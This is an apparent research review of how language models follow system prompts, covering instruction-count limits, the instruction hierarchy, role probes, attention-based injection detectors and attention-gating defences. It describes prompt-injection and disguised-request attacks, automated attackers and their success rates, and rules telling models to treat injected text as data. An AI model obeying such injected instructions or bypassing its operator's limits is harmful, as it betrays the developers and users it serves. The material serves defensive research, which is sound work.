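Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this with 15 models and up to 12 rules per request. There were 36 kinds of rule, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and a program checked each one. The average rate of obeying a single rule fell gradually as the number of rules, k, grew:

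rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight rules, models followed each rule about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of replies. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% full compliance at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between two rules' failures, where 0 means no relation. So the rules did not usually interfere with each other, and no particular combination or order avoided the problem. But multiplying the average success rate over all models for eight rules gives 0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%, far below the actual 5.7%. A few strong models account for many of the successes. A model that obeys each rule 80% of the time, for example, would obey all eight in 17% of replies.

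Asking models to plan their answer first did not help. Having them correct their work, or giving them five attempts, let them handle only one or two more rules before performance collapsed.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested longer lists. Five models had to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models also produced almost no perfect essays at 80 rules. Requiring a perfect essay is a severe standard. If failures were independent, a model with 24% perfect essays at 40 rules would still be obeying each rule more than 96% of the time.

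Models did not consistently follow more of the 160 rules when the rules were in the system prompt instead of the user's message. Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

The number of rules a model can follow also rises quickly as models improve. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500, and the models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026). Newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included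 about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000.

GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words, but it broke at least one of Vasileva's seven rules more than half the time. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50. But if it had followed each of the seven rules 99% of the time, about 93% of its replies would have been perfect, so Vasileva's rules must also have been much harder to follow. A model only has to satisfy "include the word *revenue*" once, whereas it has to track an exact sentence count until the end of the reply. The useful length of a prompt therefore depends heavily on the kind of rules it contains.

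Reorganising a long list of instructions can recover some of the loss. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes an "instruction compiler", a single call to a language model that groups related instructions, merges duplicates and adds a note about which rule takes priority in a conflict. The rewritten list helped weaker models more than strong ones, possibly because strong models can infer this structure without help.

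These tests support deleting rules that a developer doesn't need. They offer less support for replacing twenty specific rules with one general phrase. The model still has to make the same twenty decisions, and it may make them wrongly without anyone noticing, because a program can't check whether a reply "guards growth" the way it can count paragraphs.

### Detailed prompts leave gaps too

A model may not recognise every case a policy covers, even when the policy is spelled out. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, such as one that could only book medical appointments. Each prompt listed the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, rules for resisting manipulation, and sample refusals.

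The researchers then asked general-knowledge questions, which the assistants should have refused. In some tests they disguised the questions as part of the assistant's job. The appointment assistant declined to turn 8 and 2/4 into an improper fraction, but it gave the answer, 17/2, when asked to classify a patient's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The percentages below are for English questions.

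| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 70% | 4% |
| Mistral 24B | 100% | 76% |

Mistral scored high, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Extra text that directed the models back to their system prompt raised refusals of off-topic questions by up to 41%. The rule was already in the context, but the models had trouble identifying disguised questions that fell under it, and a shorter rule would not solve that problem.

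### General principles in training

The best evidence that a short principle can shape behaviour comes from training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) asked whether one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a detailed constitution. They wrote nine versions of it, such as asking which response a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer. A language model with 175 billion parameters then judged pairs of responses to nearly 98,000 prompts, using one randomly chosen version each time. The researchers used these judgments to train an assistant, much as in the second stage of Constitutional AI.

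When the researchers added data on helpfulness, the assistant trained on the general principle was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on more specific principles, and it expressed much less desire for power or self-preservation. Without the helpfulness data, it became evasive. Interpreting the principle also took a capable model. Among preference models of several sizes, only the largest reliably picked out the undesirable traits. Even that model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. Kundu and colleagues conclude that specific principles still give finer control over particular harms.

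The experiment also shows a model filling in what a principle leaves open. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants", the assistant declined to give an opinion and replied that people should decide such matters. None of the nine versions mentions political neutrality, and other readings of "best for humanity" would support a firm answer either way.

Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem. They expect the interpretation to depend on the culture, language and period of the model's training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias may be hard to detect before a company releases the model.

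In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the principle guided tens of thousands of comparisons, and the researchers could study the resulting assistant before anyone relied on it. A motto in a system prompt leaves as much open to interpretation but lacks this preparation. The model interprets it afresh in each conversation and may have been trained with quite different aims.

### A conflict inside five words

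"Guard growth and ease pain" gives a model two aims joined by "and". Suppose a user four weeks out from a knee operation says the bending exercises hurt and asks for a one-month exercise plan without them. Dropping the exercises would ease the pain now, but it might also leave the knee stiff and slow the user's recovery, which is a natural meaning of "growth" here.

To answer, the model has to settle several questions on which the directive is silent:

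1. Does "growth" mean the recovery of movement, the user's freedom to make decisions, or something else?
2. Does "pain" mean today's discomfort or the pain that a stiff knee could cause for years? With the longer view, easing pain becomes a reason to keep the exercises.
3. Which aim comes first if they really do conflict?
4. How much pain is normal at this stage, and which symptoms suggest an injury or infection?
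5. Does the user's own choice settle the matter?
6. Should the model write the plan, refuse, ask a question or send the user to a physiotherapist?

The fourth question is about medicine, and the model has to rely on facts from its training. The others are about values and manners, and their answers also come from training.

A model could write the plan as requested, urge the user to keep going, or offer gentler exercises and suggest asking the physiotherapist about the pain. Each reply is arguably faithful to the directive. Many chatbots would probably choose the third even without a system prompt. Two models with different training could reply differently given the same five words.

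A developer could add, "If these conflict, put lasting recovery first unless the pain is severe or getting worse." This answers the third question and part of the second. But it doesn't define "severe," and it would be bad guidance for a dying patient who wants only comfort. An exception for that patient would need another sentence, and other cases would need more. Each addition leaves less for training to fill in but gives the model another rule to misapply or forget.

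The short version also leaves room for argument. If the model's first reply is hesitant, the user can answer that skipping the exercises eases pain, and nothing in the directive rules out that reading.

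## Where a system prompt's authority comes from

A system prompt has authority if a model follows it even when a user asks for something incompatible. Attention does not give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, so developers have to train the model to do so. In tests, models from 2024 usually followed the user's instruction when it conflicted with the system prompt. Training has improved a lot since then, and OpenAI's newest model almost always follows the system prompt in the company's own tests.

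### Why attention does not rank roles

The formula for an attention logit has no term for who wrote a token, so role tags can affect attention only by changing the vectors the formula uses. An early attention head can copy the information that a sentence came after a system tag into the vectors of that sentence's tokens. Later layers can then use that information, but whether this happens depends on how the model was trained.

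Suppose a model has identical vectors for the system tag and the user tag. It receives "Answer only in French" under a system tag, then "Answer only in English" under a user tag. Swapping the tags while leaving the sentences in place doesn't change the next token's probabilities, because the calculation is the same. The model may still favour one sentence for its position or wording, but not for its role. The priority that a role gives an instruction is therefore the change in those probabilities when the tags are swapped.

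In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in "kernel mode", with full access to the machine. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that a system message's precedence is "not directly programmed but learned", which leaves it open to accidental errors as well as attacks. They cite DeepSeek R1 as a model whose developers apparently gave this precedence little attention. R1's published chat template puts the system message at the front of the conversation without a tag to identify it.

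A developer can also build roles into the architecture by adding to every token a learned vector for its role. Mu and colleagues tried this with four base models. The vectors tended to help a little, but they made some results worse and gave no consistent benefit on tests full of hostile messages. The model still has to learn from training how to use them.

### The rule that developers want a model to learn

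Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the instruction hierarchy as a procedure. OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, tool. Let B(0) be the set of all possible responses, and let C(i) be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow. Working down the order,

B(i) = B(i − 1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets overlap, and B(i) = B(i − 1) if they do not.

If the system message says to answer only in French, the first step limits the model to French responses. If the user then asks for fewer than 50 words, the model should choose from French responses under that length. If the user instead asks for English, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request and choose from all French responses.

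Taken literally, the procedure would have the model obey a web page that says to include a link to a certain site, because that instruction is compatible with nearly any instruction above it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction in search results and tool output as one the model should ignore. They also counted unrelated requests as violations, such as asking a car-sales assistant to explain the Navier–Stokes equation.

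### How the first training examples worked

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI generated two kinds of training example. In the first, the lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher one. A language model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers placed these pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained a model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

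In the second kind, the instructions conflict, and the model should respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For instance, the system message is an instruction to list the main verbs in a text, and the text includes an order to say only "Howdy, partner!" The correct output lists the verbs, including those in the order itself. If the model can't proceed sensibly by ignoring the lower-ranking instruction, it should refuse.

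The researchers produced correct answers for tasks like the verb list by telling the model, in an extra system message, to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded cases in which the model obeyed the injected instruction anyway, then trained on the remaining answers without the extra message. Anthropic's researchers later used the same technique, deleting the instructions that had drawn better responses from Claude.

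The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and ordinary ones, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password. In two tests made up of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, the trained model refused more often, but it did about as well as before on other harmless requests.

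Writing the hierarchy into the system message as an explicit list of priorities was far less effective than training the model to follow it, although adding the message to the trained model sometimes helped further. Stating a prompt's priority in the prompt itself works only if the model already gives that prompt some priority.

Later methods differ mainly in how they generate conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels instead of three and treats violations near the top as more serious than those near the bottom. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the two responses in a training pair.

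### Conflicts between simple format instructions

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether six models from 2024 had learned the rule. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as English against French or at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message along with the task. They then swapped the two, which made 1,200 cases in all, and used a program to check which instruction each response satisfied.

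The table shows how often the models obeyed a single instruction and how often they obeyed only the system instruction when two instructions conflicted. The emphasised version added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. The average also includes versions that repeated the task in both messages and versions with longer, more detailed prompts.

| Model | One instruction alone | Conflict | Conflict, emphasised | Average over all conflicts |
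|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The models could follow these instructions, so the failures came from the conflict. Some responses followed neither the system prompt's instruction nor the user's. Even when both instructions were in the user's message, all six models favoured lower case over capitals and more sentences over fewer.

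OpenAI's two models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to instruction-hierarchy training. One model pointed out a conflict in only 2% of its responses, and the other in 12%. When they did point one out, they followed the user's instruction less than 1% of the time, but about half the time they satisfied neither instruction.

The researchers then tested whether social status affected responses more than a role tag did. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the system message or the higher-status source, counting only responses that satisfied exactly one instruction.

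| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies from their original training text, and that these hierarchies influence models more than role tags do. The evidence is strongest for consensus. In the social tests, the researchers varied the order of the instructions and which one came from the higher-status source, so a model that ignored status should score about 50%. When the sources were a CEO and an intern, Qwen scored barely above 50%, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO.

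The comparison with system prompts is also uneven because the system's instruction always came first, in a separate message from the task, while the user's came later and next to the task. Part of Qwen's increase from 14.4% to 54.0% may come from removing this disadvantage in position. Still, the experiment shows that the system role was not strong enough to overcome it.

### Training on realistic system prompts

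Real system prompts are more complicated than a rule about sentence length. Mu and colleagues collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where people publish their own assistants. One made the model play Carlos the Duck, who may communicate only through quacks and actions. Another was for an assistant that should write sales emails and refuse all other requests, but when a user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a television subscription, Llama 3.1 8B wrote it.

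The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the rules in each of 1,850 prompts and write about five user messages that respected them and five that conflicted with at least one. GPT-4o answered all the messages, and its answers became part of a larger training set. In a further stage, the researchers paired GPT-4o's answers with poor ones from an older Mistral model and applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

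The table gives the percentage of tests passed. In RealGuardrails, the handwritten messages either respect or conflict with a prompt's rules, and the distractors demonstrate unrelated tasks. System-Rules sets rules for games and security tasks, and hostile users try to break them. TensorTrust tests whether a model can guard an access code without refusing people who know it. System-IFEval puts IFEval's checkable instructions in the system message.

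| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With examples | With examples and pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 47.3 | 50.6 | 66.9 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 46.9 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 61.9 | 29.2 | 81.0 | 54.6 | 81.5 | 69.0 |
| System-Rules | 54.9 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 56.6 |
| TensorTrust | 55.5 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 56.4 |
| System-IFEval | 66.2 | 64.3 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 74.7 |

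After both stages of training, a model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on three of the five tests. Training on good examples alone was not enough, and it more than halved the score on distractors. The model apparently also needed examples of wrong answers. Its RealGuardrails scores may be somewhat inflated, because its training prompts came from the same websites as the test prompts, and GPT-4o both wrote the example answers and judged the results. However, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the researchers' own 94% of the time.

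Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, gave uneven results. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o on RealGuardrails and System-IFEval, but about the same on System-Rules and TensorTrust. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model more with finding the relevant rule in its context than with resolving a conflict. DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model, but the fully trained Llama model scored higher on every test.

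Adding rules caused failures even when no instructions conflicted. The researchers took the prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each telling the model to output certain text under a certain condition. Ordinary user messages triggered the rules. All five models tested, including o3-mini and R1, handled a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The published prompts in the study contained 5.1 rules on average. So a model can give the system role the right priority and still fail to follow the system prompt.

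### How a model represents a conflict

A model might break the hierarchy because it fails to detect the conflict, or because it detects the conflict but resolves it the wrong way. Zeng (2025) investigated this in *Who is In Charge?* using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Zeng expanded the tests of Geng and colleagues to about 120,000 prompts and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response would satisfy the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or neither.

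The predictions improved quickly over the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32, before the model had written anything. All the probes had an AUC above 0.89. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

The score of 0.89 is less impressive here than it sounds because Zeng pooled three outcomes that were not equally common. If one outcome made up 85% of cases, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave the same odds would score about 0.89. The improvement from layer to layer is better evidence that the activations contain the decision.

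A probe also gives a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to obeying the higher-ranking side. Zeng found that the direction for system over user had cosines of 0.02, 0.03 and −0.02 with those for the three social hierarchies, about what two random directions would have in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The social directions had cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 with one another, small but well above chance. The model does not seem to represent the system's priority as another case of social authority.

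Zeng also tried to transfer the stronger social effect to system prompts by adding a vector, the average difference between the two kinds of activation. In a question about the capital of China, one message asked for at most five words and the other for at least thirty. Adding enough of the vector shortened the reply whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng thinks the vector amplified instruction-following regardless of role, but it may just have made replies shorter. A random vector of the same magnitude also shortened replies in one of the two arrangements of roles.

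### Text that sounds like another role

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked whether models keep track of who wrote each piece of text. To build role probes, they placed passages of ordinary web text inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply and tool output. Each passage had the same words in every role, and extra filler text prevented the probes from relying on position, so the probes could distinguish the roles only by how the tags affected the model's activations.

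For any token, a probe returns a probability for each role. The researchers applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, as it processed a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags. Although the probes were trained only on tags, they responded to style, which suggests that the model represents both in much the same way.

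The result held for user messages in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues put the user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, the probes still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

These readings also predicted failures. In 1,000 trials with a hostile instruction in tool output, gpt-oss-20b followed the instruction 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated it least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where the probe rated it most like user text. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for how the instruction was presented. Ye and colleagues conclude that many injections succeed because the model misidentifies the source of the instruction, not because it identifies the source correctly and disobeys the hierarchy.

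Position mattered more than the tag for the system role. The researchers removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the tagged system prompt scored about 5%. The score also dropped quickly as the text went on when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start.

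This is some of the best evidence for a short opening directive. If a model treats only the first few dozen tokens as system text, a five-word directive fits entirely within them, but most of a long constitution does not. However, the researchers measured this in only one model. Developers also can't always use those first tokens. In the gpt-oss models, for example, OpenAI's own system message occupies them.

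A model may not obey text even when its activations register that text as system text. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 of the conflicting prompts from *Control Illusion* and compared how strongly its activations registered the system role and the user role. The ratio predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUC of 0.74, versus 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens. The ratio is useful, but it leaves much of the model's behavior on these prompts unexplained.

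### Attention without authority

A model can attend to a system prompt, use information from it and still follow the user. Zeng's second experiment shows this in Llama 3.1 8B. For each instruction, Zeng multiplied the attention weights by the value vectors, summed the results over all heads and layers, and measured how far the sum pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. In 25.6% of conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions. The system's contribution was larger in only 10.9% of these cases. When the conflict was between a majority and a minority of experts, the majority's contribution was larger 71.7% of the time.

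In those cases, the system instruction had a measurable influence, but the user's instruction had a larger one. The measure captures only the instructions' direct influence, because it leaves out information that other tokens had already copied from them.

Mu and colleagues also tried using split-softmax to increase attention to the system message, in all layers and in various groups of middle layers, but saw little improvement. Contrastive decoding, which amplifies the prompt's whole effect on the output, did improve the same Llama model's scores. Attention steering worked better with V-Steer, but in those experiments the researchers told the software which words to favour. The same boost would also strengthen a user's instruction, so it doesn't give the model a way to recognise which instruction ranks higher.

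### How much training has improved obedience

One objection to *Control Illusion* is that it tested old models, and developers have since trained newer ones much harder. Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, give the most detailed account of this training. Each of their tasks has a simple high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a Python program that checks whether the response follows it. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tests it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model in training for responses that pass the check.

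A model could earn much of this reward by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers added tasks in which the request only looks forbidden and refusing it counts as a failure. For example, the user might ask for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Without these tasks, the average score for helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

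The table shows results for GPT-5 Mini before and after this training. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84 | 95 |
| Developer against user | 83 | 95 |
| System against developer | 86 | 86 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 82 | 89 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 88 | 95 |
| TensorTrust, system against user | 86 | 94 |
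| OpenAI's prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
| Requests that only look forbidden | 79 | 100 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71 | 66 |

The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Several of these tests looked quite different from the training tasks, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden requests. People who could refine their attacks over many attempts still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model's chat answers were preferred less often, which suggests that it became slightly worse in ordinary use.

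Guo and colleagues also put a written safety policy in the system prompt and measured how often the model behaved unsafely. With the same policy, the rate fell from 6.6% before training to 0.7% afterwards, so training had changed how much authority the text had. Repeating the system instruction after the user's message made the original model more robust, but after training, such additions brought little benefit for the capability lost, and some made the model less robust.

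OpenAI's largest models score higher still. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions and 3.77% of instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's successor failed against 0.01% and 0.21% respectively, so hidden instructions succeeded about one eighteenth as often.

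The attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the scores are weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist mainly by recognising attack patterns and would remain vulnerable to new ones. The broad gains in IH-Challenge are evidence against the strongest version of this view. Role probes on Astra could help settle this, but they require access to its activations, which OpenAI has not released. Not every developer has caught up, since the three models in the V-Steer experiments of 2026 still rarely followed the system side without help.

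A model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly would still get little guidance from "Guard growth and ease pain". The hierarchy settles a conflict only when the model can tell that a request is incompatible with the system prompt. The safety policies in the IH-Challenge experiments covered named categories of content, but almost any request can be read as guarding growth or easing pain, so the model could treat it as compatible and do what the user asked.

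## Whether a short prompt can withstand deliberate attack

A hostile message passes through the same attention heads as the system prompt, so the attention a directive receives doesn't protect it from an attacker. Controlling attention can still help. The best demonstration so far, from October 2026, cut the success rate of a strong attack from 97% to 10%. It did this by labelling which text to trust, without using the length of the system prompt.

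### The attacker's tokens use the same softmax

Once a hostile message is in the context, every later position can attend to both the message and the directive in every ordinary attention layer. Li says that standard attention treats privileged instructions and untrusted data "with equal priority".

The share formula shows what this means for an eight-token prompt. Suppose a directive has k tokens with a logit advantage of D over the rest of the context, and a hostile message has m tokens with an advantage of E. Then

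attention on the directive / attention on the hostile message = (k/m)·exp(D − E)

If the directive has 8 tokens, the message has 200, and their advantages are equal, the directive gets one twenty-fifth as much attention as the message. To get equal attention, each directive token would need an extra advantage of ln(25), or about 3.2, which is more than half the average spread of logits in Gemma 2B. An attacker can widen the gap again by lengthening the message, and although a developer can respond by lengthening the prompt, it would then no longer be short.

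The hostile message also tends to be closer to the reply. In a sliding-window layer, it may still be inside the window after the directive has dropped out. The attacker writes after the developer has written the directive, and so can tailor the message to it.

Placing the directive first gives the developer one advantage. The model computes the vectors for the hostile message after processing the directive, so it can represent the message as conflicting with its instructions. Whether it does so depends on training.

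Marking trusted text in a way the attacker can't copy would break this symmetry. Ordinary words can't do this, since a user can type "this rule outranks all others" as easily as a developer can. Role tags are better because chat software can reserve the real tags for itself and convert imitations into ordinary tokens. But tags help only to the extent that the model has learned to rely on them, and Ye and colleagues found that models give more weight to a text's style than to its tags. A stronger marker would act directly on the model's computation.

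### Where attention goes during an injection

Several prompt injection detectors rely on the competition between the directive and the hostile text. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave models an instruction, such as to judge the attitude of a sentence, followed by data that sometimes contained a hostile instruction. They measured the share of attention that the last input token gave to the original instruction. When the data contained an injection, certain heads in the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B attended much less to the original instruction and more to the injected one. The researchers call this the distraction effect, and it was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

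To turn the effect into a detector, they looked for heads that separate the two cases cleanly. They used 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injection, and kept a head if

average share without injection − 4 standard deviations > average share with injection + 4 standard deviations

About 3 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B (0.3%) passed. The detector averages the instruction's share of attention over these heads and flags the input if the average is too low. On two public test sets, its AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models. When Hung and colleagues averaged over every head in Llama 3 instead, the AUC on one of these sets fell from 0.99 to 0.82, so most heads add noise. In the selected heads, the instruction's share fell only slightly as the data got longer, which suggests that a few heads can resist dilution, at least over the lengths tested.

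The detector did much worse on agents that use software tools. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested it on the same five models. They also built a variant, AttnDA, that weights each head separately and can use heads whose attention to the instruction rises during an attack. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on synthetic data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
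|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single messages) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (an email assistant) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agents on tasks with several steps) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

In AgentDojo, the hostile instruction is part of a long, structured tool output, such as a list of bank transactions. There, 41.7% of Qwen2 1.5B's attention heads attended more to the user's task when an injection was present, the opposite of the expected shift. Attention Tracker discards all such heads. The exact percentage is unreliable because the sample had only 51 cases and about a quarter of the heads changed direction too often between resamples to count as stable. Still, the results show that attention doesn't always move away from the authorised instruction during an attack.

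Attention patterns can also help to locate an injection. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, which uses the attention from the reply to each token of the retrieved data to estimate whether that token belongs to an injected instruction. It deletes the suspicious tokens so that the model can do the original task with the rest. Rennervate uses the model's attention only as a source of information and does not change it.

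### Why the shift does not show cause

A detector can work well without revealing why an attack succeeds. Most test sets record only whether an injection is present, and a model may attend to an injection and then ignore it. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two classifiers on the same measurements, which are each head's attention to the instruction as a share of its attention to the instruction and data combined. One classifier predicts whether the input contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the model will obey it. The system blocks an input only if both predictions are positive, which avoids refusing a user's task when the model would have resisted the attack. Qin and colleagues found that the two predictions draw on different attention signals.

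Even if a shift in attention toward an injection predicts that the model will obey it, the shift may be a result of that obedience rather than its cause. Suppose the injection's wording causes the early layers to wrongly represent it as the current task. Later heads that collect information about the current task would then attend to the injection, and the model would obey it. Moving attention back to the system prompt in those later heads might come too late to change the outcome.

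Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a gap of this kind in the residual stream. They trained probes to tell whether a command in the input was an instruction to carry out or data to process. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes had an AUC of 0.92 even when the researchers reversed the usual link between quotation marks and data. They then took 100 pairs of requests, one for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and copied only the component of the model's internal state along the instruction–data direction from one run into the other. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the test measures the model's sensitivity to that direction more than its response to a change of role. Still, it shows that a signal can be readable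 in layers where editing it has no effect on behaviour.

Attention steering experiments give some evidence that attention affects compliance causally, since raising attention to an instruction usually makes the model more likely to follow it. But those experiments mostly involved ordinary requests. Testing whether attention matters under attack requires changing it during an attack.

### How Heads of Security changes attention

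Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, do this with learned gates. Software outside the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Normally the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are trusted, and the output of tools is untrusted. Each head then adds a number to its attention logits that depends on the labels:

new logit = s(i, j) + log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g))

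The value of g depends on the head and on the labels of the attending token (i) and the token it attends to (j). Adding log σ(g) to the attention logit multiplies the logit's exponential by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to trusted text and 70% to untrusted text. If the gate σ(g) is nearly 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the trusted share rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or about 81%.

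Three labels give nine combinations, so each head has nine gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, which makes 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 trained numbers, while the model's 70 billion weights stay fixed. If all the text has the same label, every logit in a head changes by the same amount and the softmax cancels the change, so the model behaves exactly as before.

Shilov and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train the gates on pairs of responses to inputs containing an injection. The preferred response followed the user's instruction and the rejected one followed the injection. They compared the result with SecAlign, a leading defence that trains on the same kind of pairs but adjusts many more parameters (349 million for the Llama model).

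### Adaptive attacks

The main test used RL-Hammer, a method that trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning to write injections that work against a particular target. The researchers trained separate attackers against the original models, the defended models and GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI. They then tested each attacker on all the targets, with 100 goals it had not seen in training. The table gives the attack success rate for a fixed set of injections and for the strongest trained attacker.

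| Target | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, strongest trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, strongest trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |

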